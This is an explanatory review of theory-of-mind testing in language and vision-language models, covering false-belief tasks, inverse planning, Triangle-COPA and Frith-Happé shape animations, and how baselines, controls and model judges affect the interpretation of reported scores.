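# Theory-of-mind tests for language models using moving shapes, generated dialogues and synthetic video

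## What theory of mind is and what a test of it must show

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Someone who watches a colleague stop at the office door, pat her pockets and walk back to her desk will assume that she wants her keys and believes they are on the desk. The observer cannot see the desire or the belief and infers both from what she does.

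The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, in research on chimpanzees. Later researchers studied how children acquire the ability and why some people struggle with it. Since about 2023, many researchers have also tested for it in large language models, which answer text with text, and in vision-language models, which also take images or video frames. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than ten recent collections of test questions, most of them based on established psychological tasks.

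Specialists do not quite agree on what to call the ability to attribute mental states. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of experts whether they accepted proposed definitions. Ninety percent accepted "mentalizing" as the word for this ability, and 80% accepted that "theory of mind" should mean only one way of doing it, by applying everyday knowledge of how minds work. Researchers studying language models have mostly kept the older usage, in which "theory of mind" means the ability itself.

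### The false-belief task

The best-known test is a short story about two girls. *1985 paper on the theory of mind* (Saxe, 2008) gives a version in which Sally puts her ball in a basket and goes outside. While Sally is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back.

In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child being tested must then say where Sally will look for the ball. Five-year-olds say she will look in the basket. Three-year-olds consistently pick the box, where the ball really is. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that most children with autism failed the task, while most children with Down syndrome passed it.

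Sally has a false belief, meaning a belief that the observer knows to be wrong. The task needs a false belief because if Sally had stayed and watched, she would look in the box, and a child who knew nothing about minds could answer correctly by pointing at the ball. Her false belief comes from an information asymmetry, meaning that some participants know something that others do not.

"Where will Sally look?" is a question about first-order belief, what one person believes about the world. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a question about second-order belief, what one person believes that another believes. In the plain story the answer to both is the basket, so a respondent who ignored Anne altogether would still get the second question right. A small change separates them. Suppose Sally sees the move through a window and Anne does not notice. Sally will now go to the box, and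 Anne expects her to go to the basket. (Not everyone counts in the same way. The measure that Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave to adults counts the participant's own perspective as level one, so its "level two" involves a single mental state.)

### Inverse planning

The Sally-Anne story gives the reader Sally's goal and everything she saw. Usually an observer has only the behaviour and must work backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave a mathematical form to one account of how people do this. Planning runs forwards: given what I want and what I believe, which actions make sense? Inverse planning runs the other way, and the observer asks which goals and beliefs would make the observed actions sensible. Bayes' rule turns that into a calculation:

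P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The left side is the probability of a goal and belief once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. The second, the prior, is how plausible that combination was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every candidate pair of goal and belief, then scales the results to add up to one.

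*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student leaving his office. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the far parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus, but not today. Which food does he like best?

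The table works through three candidates. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Favourite truck, and what he expects in the far spot | Prior | Chance he walks past the Korean truck | Chance he turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Result after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican (Korean second); expects Mexican | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Lebanese; expects Lebanese | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
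| Korean; expects an empty spot | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Only the first candidate makes both halves of the walk sensible. The 16 people who watched this scene agreed. They judged that the student most wanted Mexican food, even though it never appears in the scene, and had probably believed, falsely, that the Mexican truck was in the far spot.

Baker and colleagues' full model calculates what the student can see from each position, how each sight changes his beliefs, and what he then does. It allows for imperfect choices by having him pick each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility is the value of a meal minus a penalty for walking to it. β can range from 0, where he wanders at random, to very high values, where he always takes the best action. At values in between, one odd step does not overturn the inference. The 2009 model was simpler because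 its agents could see their whole maze, so their beliefs always matched the facts and the model had to infer only their goal.

Many pairs of goal and belief fit the same walk, so the answer to a test question such as "what does she want?" is the most probable one and is seldom certain. Inverse planning is also only one of several competing theories of how people infer goals and beliefs. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in this area, but also describes simulation theory, which holds that we predict what others will do by asking what we would do in their place.

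### Two conditions for a valid test

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and found that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. Some do not require the participant to represent any mental state. They proposed two conditions that a task should meet.

The non-merging condition requires the other person's mental state to differ from the respondent's own. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark of generated conversations, gives an example that fails this condition. You and a friend both believe the TV remote is on the sofa, and someone asks you where your friend thinks it is. If you answer "on the sofa", nobody can tell whether you consulted your friend's belief or your own.

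It is unclear what a language model's "own" belief would be. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model the whole conversation, including the part one character missed. The model then has information the character lacks, and an answer about the character's belief is wrong if it relies on that information.

The other condition, confusingly called mentalizing, is that no simpler process should be able to explain success. Recognising joy from laughter fails this condition because it only requires sorting faces and sounds into categories. The Sally-Anne story can also fail it when the respondent is a language model. The text mentions the basket before the box, so the rule "name the first container" gives the right answer. Such a rule is a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without reasoning about mental states. A second version of the story, in which Sally stays in the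 room and sees the move, exposes the shortcut because the rule still produces "basket" when the right answer is "box".

Psychologists have long used matched tasks of this kind. Critics of the autism result suggested that the children failed because they could not resist pointing at the ball. Saxe describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in the basket, Anne moves it, and the child says where the ball will be in the photograph. This task is about as hard as the false-belief task but involves no one's beliefs. Children with autism passed it and still failed the false-belief task, which counts against the impulse-control explanation. A language model that passes both tasks, however, may be good at tracking out-of-date records in general, with beliefs as one example.

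Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, gave preliminary ratings to 27 existing tasks. False-belief stories and films of naturalistic social scenes met both conditions. Comic strips did not meet the non-merging condition. Animations of geometric shapes and the test in which people read emotions from photographs of eyes met neither condition.

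That verdict is a problem for tests that use moving shapes, but there is some evidence against it. Montgomery and colleagues gave five measures to 207 young adults and found that a shape-animation task loaded on the same statistical factor as false-belief questions and stories about non-literal speech, meaning that scores on the three tended to rise and fall together. But most of the correlations between tasks were very weak, and the shared factor was related to vocabulary, so the common element could be skill with narratives.

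A better reason to keep using moving shapes is that the two conditions apply to the questions a test asks, and the same medium can be used for good and bad questions. The food-truck scenes, for example, are animations of a triangle on a grid. The observer knows that the Mexican truck is absent but can make sense of the triangle's behaviour only by assuming that the triangle believes the truck is there, which satisfies non-merging. Baker and colleagues also tested a simpler model, which maps movements directly onto ratings without representing beliefs or plans, and concluded that it could not reproduce people's judgements.

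### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Each item has a stimulus (the story, conversation or video), a question about it, and a ground truth, which is the answer the test counts as correct and the procedure used to determine it. In a Sally-Anne story, the ground truth follows from the plot. For the food trucks, the researchers instead compared their model with the average ratings of human viewers. Agreement with viewers shows that a model judges as people do, but not necessarily that it is right about the agent.

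The chance baseline is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 33.3% with three. Chen and colleagues report that, among current video tests, MMToM-QA has two options per question and MuMA-ToM has three, so a score of 60% is 10 points above chance on the first and almost 27 on the second. Guessers can also beat the baseline by luck, especially on a short test. On 100 two-choice questions, about 3% of them would score 60% or more. If 70% of the correct answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" scores 70%, so 70% is a more sensible baseline than 50%.

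The metric is the rule that turns answers into a score, and a different rule can produce a very different score. Under the rule proposed with ToMi, a 2019 set of template-written stories, a story counts as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. With six two-choice questions per story, this lowers a guesser's expected score from 50% to 1.6%. A model that answers 90% of single questions correctly, with independent errors, gets only 53% of stories right.

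A human baseline is the score people get on the same items, so it depends on who is tested. Kim and colleagues used a small and rather unusual sample of computer science graduate students, who solved 32 sets of questions under the same instructions as the models. On tests borrowed from the clinic, many healthy adults score near the maximum. Tsui and colleagues think this may be because the tasks were designed to detect impairment. Among adults without a diagnosis, a multiple-choice test with animated triangles had an internal consistency (the degree to which its items measure the same thing) of 0.62, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Such a test does little to distinguish levels of ability, so a model's score is hard to interpret even if it equals the human average.

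### Three kinds of stimulus

Animations of simple shapes, which date back to a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, leave out faces, speech and personal history, but they let the experimenter control every movement, obstacle and plausible goal. Generated conversations, which a program or a prompted language model writes from a specification, leave out gaze, tone of voice and the speakers' past acquaintance, but they come with an exact record of who was present when each fact came up. Synthetic videos, made in simulators of homes or games, include bodies, rooms and objects but lack most of the variety of real settings. The simulator can log where everything is and what each character does.

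In all three tests, the model is a passive observer that answers questions about others' interactions but takes no part in them. Chen and colleagues make the same point about the benchmarks in their survey.

### What to ask about a reported score

How far a test's correct answers can be trusted depends on where they came from. If a program set them, it matters whether its rule is sound. A rule that everyone in a room heard what someone said there, for example, would sometimes be wrong. If people set them, the number of people and how often they disagreed matter. If a planning model set them, they are correct only for agents who act roughly like those in the model, and real people are often less efficient than a simulated shape moving through a maze.

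A test score must also be compared with what a respondent with no theory of mind would get. The minimum comparison is with random guessing. Video tests allow a stricter one, the single-input control, in which the model gets only the text or only the video. If a model that never sees the video does nearly as well as one that does, the wording of the questions is giving away the answers, and the score is poor evidence that the model understood what the people on screen were doing.

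Finally, we need to ask what the result is supposed to generalise to. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses a well-known study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. That result can be read as a finding about those tasks, about false-belief reasoning in general, or about theory of mind as such, and each reading needs more evidence than the one before. Researchers also dispute whether matching people's answers is enough, or whether the model must reach them in the same way. A claim that the model can follow a real conversation among several people needs still more evidence, because nobody has arranged the facts so that each question has one answer, and the model may have to speak before it is sure.

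## Moving shapes with two-choice questions

The 1944 Heider-Simmel film is silent and lasts about two and a half minutes. To make it, Heider and Simmel (1944, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*) cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and moved them slightly between exposures. The only other thing on screen is a rectangle, which they called the house, with a section that opens and closes like a door.

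The large triangle goes into the house and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc arrive outside. The large triangle comes out and fights the small one, and the disc goes inside during the fight. The large triangle follows and chases the disc around the house until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The small triangle and the disc then shut the large triangle in. It escapes and chases them twice around the house. They leave, and it smashes the walls.

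That summary is already an interpretation, since cardboard shapes cannot fight or chase. Heider and Simmel used similar words in their list of scenes because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

### What viewers reported

Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture". Only one described it almost entirely as geometry, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story.

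Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people and answered ten questions. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, but they disagreed about why the triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, and 11 thought the large triangle was simply a bully. One saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

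The last group, 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One described a prisoner who escapes from the people sent to kill him, and another described a married couple arguing over their child.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced these interpretations. The large triangle seems to hit the small one because it rushes up and stops at the moment of contact, just as the small one starts moving in the same direction. In the reversed film, the small triangle seems to do the hitting. When one shape follows another without touching it, the shape behind could be chasing or the shape in front could be leading, and viewers decide which from the rest of the story. In the forward film, almost everyone who described the run around the house saw the large triangle chasing the other two. Of the nine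 viewers who clearly named an instigator in the reversed film, four saw the pair chasing the large triangle and five saw the large triangle leading the pair.

### Why the film needed fixed answers

Heider and Simmel said that they were not trying to find out whether viewers' responses were correct. A benchmark has to judge correctness, and their film provides little basis for doing so. Gordon (2016), in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, names two problems. A program must first recognise actions in the images, which takes a lot of work before any reasoning about minds begins. And nobody has specified the correct output, so researchers cannot easily compare two programs, or even two versions of the same one. For example, it is unclear whether a model that reports an angry mother and her children is wrong, since one of the 36 viewers said the same.

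The ambiguity affects some parts of the story more than others. As Gordon (2025) points out in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative*, the disc and the small triangle might be siblings, a couple or cellmates, but this hardly matters to the main story, in which they work together against a third character.

One way to deal with disagreement among people is to compare a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of 258 experiments from 100 published papers, does this because many of its questions, such as who is to blame for a bad outcome, have no objectively right answer.

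Triangle-COPA, which Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon published in 2015, takes the opposite approach and keeps only questions on which people agree. (COPA stands for Choice of Plausible Alternatives, an older text-only test in the same format.) It has 100 questions, each about a short scene with the characters from the original film. A typical question asks why a character did something or how it feels, and offers two answers. The correct answer is the one that several human raters all chose. Each scene comes as an English description, as statements in formal logic, and as a video, so researchers can test a system's reasoning without requiring it to interpret video.

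Requiring perfect agreement gives every question one answer, but it also fixes the human score at 100%. Because that score results from how the test's makers selected the questions, a new group of people might score lower. The viewers also agreed only on which of two options was better. In Question 68, a big triangle and a circle each kiss a small triangle, wave and leave, and the correct answer is that they are its parents. Viewers who had to come up with their own answer might have said they were its grandparents, or friends going home.

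### How a solver scores explanations

Question 83 shows how a program can answer such questions by explicit reasoning. A circle runs past two triangles and pushes the small one, and the big one chases the circle. Asked why, the raters chose the answer that the big triangle is angry about the push over the answer that it is friends with the circle and wants to say hello.

Gordon's 2016 solver works from the logical version, an ordered list of events: the circle approaches the small triangle, the circle pushes it, and the big triangle chases the circle. The solver searches for assumptions from which all of these events would follow, a form of reasoning called abduction.

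Rules about behaviour have exceptions, which are awkward to express in formal logic. For example, angry people do not always chase the person they are angry with. Gordon's method, Etcetera Abduction, therefore adds an "etcetera" condition to every rule, which stands for everything else that must be true for the rule to work, and gives this condition a probability. Under one rule, x chases y if x is angry at y and an etcetera condition with probability 0.2 holds. Other rules explain a chase as a game of tag (0.2), an attempted robbery (0.3) or an attempt to scare someone (0.5). A fallback rule with probability 0.01 allows a chase to happen without further explanation.

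The score of an explanation is the product of the probabilities of everything it assumes. For Question 83, the best explanation is this one:

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| The circle has a goal | 0.5 |
| The goal is an attack on the small triangle | 0.1 |
| Someone with that goal approaches the victim | 0.3 |
| Someone with that goal pushes the victim | 0.1 |
| The big triangle likes the small triangle | 0.2 |
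| Someone who likes the victim is angry at the attacker | 0.9 |
| Someone who is angry chases the person they are angry at | 0.2 |
| The events happen in this order | 1.0 |
| **Product** | **0.000054** |

This explanation includes the big triangle's anger at the circle, so the solver picks the right answer. Gordon gets the tiny product by treating the assumptions as independent, which makes the calculation easy. The product is only useful for ranking explanations.

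An assumption counts only once, even if it helps explain several events, so the method favours stories in which one cause explains a lot. For example, the attack helps explain the approach, the push and the anger. If the solver had to assume the attack separately for each event (along with the goal behind it, where needed), the score would be 200 times lower.

This also lets the solver use context. If the chase were the only event, the solver would choose the fallback rule, at 0.01. Explaining the chase by anger would require an attack (0.1), a liking for the victim (0.2), anger (0.9) and a chase (0.2), which multiply to 0.0036. But once the solver has assumed an attack to explain the approach and the push, the anger explanation needs only the last three, which multiply to 0.036, so the solver chooses it over the fallback.

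The method resembles inverse planning, but Gordon set the probabilities by hand, such as how likely an angry character is to chase someone. Baker and colleagues' model instead calculates how likely each action is.

### What 91 out of 100 shows

The solver answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. In 56 of those cases the correct answer was part of the top-ranked explanation. In the other 35 it appeared further down the list but above the wrong answer.

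Most of the nine failures involved feelings that result from a scene. In Question 65, a big triangle pulls a small triangle away from a circle that is hugging it, and the question is how the two feel. A rule that people are unhappy when someone separates them from their friends would be easy to write, but it would not help, because the solver works backwards from events to causes and the unhappiness is an effect that explains none of the events. This is a gap because people use theory of mind to predict as well as to explain.

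Question 100 failed for a different reason. A circle knocks, and a triangle goes to the door but hesitates to open it because it feels conflicted. The English text mentions the hesitation, but the logical version stops when the triangle reaches the door. The versions of a question do not always contain the same information, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The bigger problem with the score of 91 is that Gordon wrote the rules for these particular questions. Gordon used 136 commonsense rules and 116 base rates for actions and states, and set the probabilities by intuition. The rules list four motives for a chase, including anger but not the wish to say hello, so they already favour the right answer to Question 83.

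Gordon acknowledges this. Triangle-COPA was meant for developing programs, and the 2016 paper treats the nine failures as the most interesting result. In 2025, Gordon wrote that a similar set of 81 rules, built for the original Heider-Simmel film, would not give humanlike interpretations of any other film. The score of 91 is good evidence that someone can write down the knowledge these questions require, but very weak evidence that the solver could answer a new question. To test that, someone who had not seen the rules would have to write new questions after Gordon had stopped changing the rules.

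### How much the words give away

*Affinity-based Interpretation of Triangle Social Scenarios* (Kalluri and Gervás, 2017) describes a much simpler program that also does fairly well. Kalluri and Gervás gave each action in Triangle-COPA three numbers, for how likely it is to be seen between characters on unpleasant, neutral or pleasant terms. For "argue with", these are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The program reads the events in order, updates its estimate of how each pair of characters gets along, and chooses the answer that fits that estimate better.

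In Question 10, a triangle and a circle are arguing, and the circle turns around and leaves. The program must choose whether the circle is annoyed or happy with the triangle. Arguing and annoyance both suggest that the two are on bad terms, so the program answers correctly without using any information about what either character believes or wants.

Kalluri and Gervás left out 11 questions that contain a negation and 9 with only one character. Of the remaining 80, the program answered 59 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and reached no decision on 13. Guessing at random on those 13 would bring its expected score to about 82%.

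Kalluri and Gervás find this result encouraging because a lightweight model captures a good deal of social knowledge. They note that one-year-olds can already tell helping from hindering. But the result counts against using Triangle-COPA as a test of theory of mind, because Quesque and Rossetti's mentalizing condition requires that no simpler process can explain success, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant verbs is enough to answer most of these questions.

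The verbs help a model so much because whoever wrote the description had already interpreted the movements. Heider and Simmel's viewers had to work out for themselves whether one shape was chasing or leading another, whereas a model that reads "chases" has already been told.

Some questions do need more, such as Question 72, in which two triangles are strolling together when a circle picks up the little one and runs away with it. The task is to say how the big triangle feels. Kalluri and Gervás's program could not answer, because the big triangle and the circle had not interacted. A person sees at once that harming someone also affects their companion.

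### The 2024 test of vision-language models

Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*, tested two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-weight LLaVA-1.5, along with four models that accept only text. They used three prompts:

- The basic prompt contained the written scene, the question and both options, with an instruction to answer and some wording to discourage refusals.
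- The rich prompt contained the same text and told the model to treat the shapes as if they were real people.
- The vision prompt kept that instruction and both options but replaced the written scene and question with frames from the video. The model had to "choose the option that seems the most correct according to the video".

| Model | Basic text | Rich text | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
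| Gemma 7B | 67 | 68 | n/a |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 78 | 77 | n/a |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 83 | n/a |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84 | 98 | n/a |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4V | 90 | 100 | 64 |

With 100 two-choice questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. LLaVA-1.5 scored 53, which is 0.6 standard errors above 50, and nearly a third of guessers would do at least as well. GPT-4V scored 64, which is 2.8 standard errors above 50, and only about 3 guessers in 1,000 would do at least as well. GPT-4V was therefore almost certainly doing better than guessing, but the estimate of its accuracy is quite imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 73%.

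The vision prompt left out the question, so the model had to work out from the options what it was supposed to explain. The drop from 100 to 64 may therefore reflect the missing question as well as any difference between understanding a story and understanding a film.

Chemburkar and colleagues then asked both models about individual scenes and found that they struggled even with basic questions about where the shapes were relative to each other and the box. A model that cannot tell whether the circle is inside the box is unlikely to work out why it went in. Sampling frames at fixed intervals may have made things worse. A push is brief, and viewers recognise it from what happens at the moment of contact, which could easily fall between two frames. The low video scores may therefore reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning about minds.

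Other features of the test could have pushed the video scores up. The correct option in Question 83 mentions that the circle pushed the small triangle, so it retells part of the scene. A model might prefer it for being more detailed, or because chasing goes better with anger than with a greeting. Chemburkar and colleagues did not report a run with the options alone. Without one, nobody knows whether the right baseline for the video condition is 50 or something higher. (Tests with household videos more often include single-input controls of this kind.)

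Refusals make the basic-text scores harder to interpret. Chemburkar and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer, and report that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and Mixtral each refused several questions under the basic prompt, but don't say how many. If all ten of GPT-4V's errors were refusals, it was right every time it answered, and the rich prompt only made it more willing to answer. If some were wrong answers, the instruction to treat the shapes as people may also have improved its answers. Counting refusals as errors also makes the chance score of 50 a misleading comparison, because a random guesser never refuses. A model that refused 20 questions and guessed the other 80 would score about 40 on average. It would be better to report refusals separately, next to the accuracy on the questions the model answered.

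The models may also have seen the questions in training. Triangle-COPA was online years before the test, and the makers of GPT-4V and Mixtral had not disclosed their training data, so Chemburkar and colleagues could not rule out that it included the full text of Triangle-COPA. This casts the most doubt on the near-perfect text scores. Having seen the questions could also have raised the video scores, because the vision prompt included both options word for word and a model might have recognised the right one.

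As of December 2026, no one appears to have published Triangle-COPA results for a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), uses the Frith-Happé triangle animations and asks for free descriptions. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its score of 64 is almost no evidence of how well a current model would do. Rerunning the old questions would not settle this either, because they have been public for more than ten years, so a new test would need new scenes.

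## Moving shapes with free descriptions and simulated goals

The options in a two-choice question reveal part of the answer. For example, a choice between "annoyed" and "happy" reveals that the scene is about feelings, which a model might not have detected from the film alone. Researchers can avoid this by having respondents describe the film in their own words and scoring the descriptions. They can also use a program to assign each shape a goal, then test whether respondents can pick out that goal from several dozen.

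### The Frith-Happé animations

The standard films for free description are the Frith-Happé animations, which Uta Frith and Francesca Happé developed around 2000 for research on autism. Each shows a red triangle and a blue triangle for about 40 seconds. *What Do You Have in Mind?* (2019), a review of tests of mental-state reasoning, describes twelve films in three conditions:

- In the four mental-interaction films, one triangle tries to change what the other thinks or wants, for example by coaxing it out of a box.
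- In the four goal-directed films, the triangles do something simpler together, such as fighting.
- In the four random films, the triangles just drift around.

Viewers say what they saw, and the experimenter avoids any hint that the triangles might have minds.

Fulvia Castelli and colleagues published the usual scoring scales, also in 2000. Intentionality runs from 0 to 5 and measures how far a description refers to mental states. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* (Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues, 2022) gives "they just move around" as an example of a 0 and "the big triangle tries to persuade the small triangle" as a 5. Appropriateness runs from 0 to 3 and measures how well the description captures the script behind the film.

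A high appropriateness score is good for every film, but a high intentionality score is good only for the mental-interaction films. A viewer who says that a triangle drifting at random is plotting revenge scores high on intentionality and low on appropriateness. Researchers can therefore use the random films to identify respondents who describe mental states whatever they see.

The intentionality score measures more than mental-state attribution. *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* (2016) points out that one of its levels, "deliberate action in response to other's action", combines the judgement that one triangle's movement depends on the other's with the judgement that the movement is on purpose. A viewer could notice the first without the second. The same study scored appropriateness from 0 to 2, so it helps to check which version of the scales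 each study used before comparing scores.

Human raters also disagree about how to score a description. In *Two Sides of Theory of Mind* (2024), three raters scored the same answers. For the mental-interaction films, their kappa was 0.38 for intentionality and 0.50 for appropriateness, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two raters in the 2016 study had a kappa of 0.81, but that was a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged over three scales.

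The "right" description is the one the film's makers had in mind, and viewers do not always see it. Varrier and Finn (2026) criticise most studies of this kind for using a few handmade animations and marking people wrong when they disagree with the experimenter's label. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, Yun and Lu (2025) used 27 clips from another collection, in which people had acted out verbs such as "hug" or "herd" by moving two triangles on a touchscreen. When 114 students chose from the same 27 verbs, they disagreed widely about most clips and often chose a different verb from the one the actor had tried to show. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also gave answers that differed from the actors' verbs, but its answers were concentrated on fewer verbs, mainly "follow", "avoid" and "hug".

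### Nine models and sixteen stills

Kejia Zhang, Youran Sun and colleagues showed nine vision-language models the Frith-Happé films, shortened to about 20 seconds, for *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Each model got a film as one image containing sixteen stills, taken at equal intervals and numbered in order in a four-by-four grid. The prompt asked what happens in the animation and did not mention minds. The same models also took a second test, on whether a model acts on what another person can see.

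Three smaller language models then scored the descriptions on Castelli's scales. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the three scores for each film and averaged over the four films in each condition. For comparison, they used the means that Castelli and colleagues published in 2002 for typically developing adults and for autistic adults. These are the results for the mental-interaction films:

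| | Intentionality (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) | Distance to typical adults | Distance to autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 0.48 |
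| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 3.31 | 1.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 3.64 | 1.93 |
| **Mean of the nine models** | **2.31** | **0.94** | **2.13** | **0.73** |

The distances are ordinary straight-line distances, with the two scales as the axes. From the models' mean to typical adults, the calculation is

√((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = √(3.96 + 0.58) = 2.13

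The same calculation for autistic adults gives 0.73 (0.74 using the rounded means). All nine models were closer to the autistic group's mean than to the typical group's.

Zhang and colleagues treat the groups as reference points and say that the distances are not clinical assessments. A group mean does not describe any individual, and a model can produce the same two numbers as a group for different reasons, such as failing to make out the movement.

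Comparing a model's distance from each group's mean is also misleading, because the autistic group has the lower mean on both scales and any respondent who does badly enough will be nearer to it. A model that gave only blank answers and scored 0 on both scales would be 2.94 from the autistic mean and 4.62 from the typical one. Grok 4.3 is likewise nearest to the autistic group only because its scores are low. I would therefore put little weight on which group a model is nearest to, and more on every model having scored below typical adults on both scales.

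The models described the other films much better, with a mean appropriateness of 2.57 for the random films and 1.98 for the goal-directed films, compared with 0.94 for the mental-interaction films. They could describe triangles as drifting or chasing each other, but mostly failed to identify when one was coaxing or deceiving the other.

### Stills in the wrong order

A model could miss the coaxing because it is bad at attributing mental states, or because it cannot reconstruct the movement from sixteen small pictures. Zhang and colleagues ran several controls to separate these explanations.

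They compared grids with and without numbers on the stills. A respondent who understands the films should score highest on intentionality for the mental-interaction films, lower for the goal-directed films and lowest for the random ones. None of the nine models showed this order without the numbers, but five did with them, so some models had been struggling to read the stills in sequence. The numbers hardly changed the mean score for the mental-interaction films, which rose from 2.25 to 2.31. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had a median of 3.0 on those films in both versions, and reached the expected order only because its median for the goal-directed films fell from 3.0 to 2.0.

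In another control, Zhang and colleagues reversed the stills but left the numbers 1 to 16 in place, so that the models saw each film backwards. Four models took this version once each. Their mean was (2.65, 1.08) with the films running forwards and (2.56, 1.06) with the films reversed. The forward mean is a little higher than the same four models' average in the table above, (2.44, 0.96), and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but the reversed mean is close to both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are largely insensitive to the direction of time. They suspect that the models take a shortcut by matching general patterns of movement to words for social behaviour.

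The intentionality score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because people also see intentions in reversed films, as almost all of Heider and Simmel's viewers did. The appropriateness score is better evidence, because it should fall when a film is reversed if the respondent follows the direction of events. For example, if one triangle coaxes another out of a box, the reversed film shows the second triangle going back in, which fits the original script less well. The models' appropriateness score barely changed, but their descriptions already mostly missed the script, scoring about 1 out of 3, so the score had little room to fall.

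In a more informative control, the same four models saw only one frame from the middle of each film, and the prompt told them so. One frame can't show persuasion, yet their mean intentionality score for the mental-interaction films was still 1.96, about three quarters of their score with sixteen stills. For the goal-directed films it was 1.98. Models can therefore score about 2 without any information about movement. The difference between the two types of film is a better guide to what the models got from the sequence. The mental-interaction films scored 0.69 points higher than the goal-directed films with sixteen stills, and 0.02 points lower with one.

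None of this shows how well people would do with the same grids, because Castelli's participants watched moving films and Zhang and colleagues collected no human descriptions of the stills. The stills are also more than a second apart, so they can miss brief movements, as the frames from the Triangle-COPA videos could.

They chose the grid after comparing nine formats on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take video directly. Descriptions of the grid got scores 85.8% similar to descriptions of the video, with about an eighth of the input. That comparison used one model and three films, and it shows only that the grid is a fair substitute for video as Gemini 2.5 Pro processes it. The main result is that nine models describe grids of stills less well than people describe films. It is still unclear how much of that gap is due to differences in understanding intentions.

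### Model judges

The comparison is somewhat uncertain because language models scored the nine models' descriptions, while human raters scored the two reference groups. Zhang and colleagues tested their three model judges on 14 examples from Castelli's papers, and every score was within half a point of the expected one. This test was fairly easy, since nine of the examples were short phrases from the appendix that sets out the scales. Nobody has compared the judges with human raters on the nine models' descriptions.

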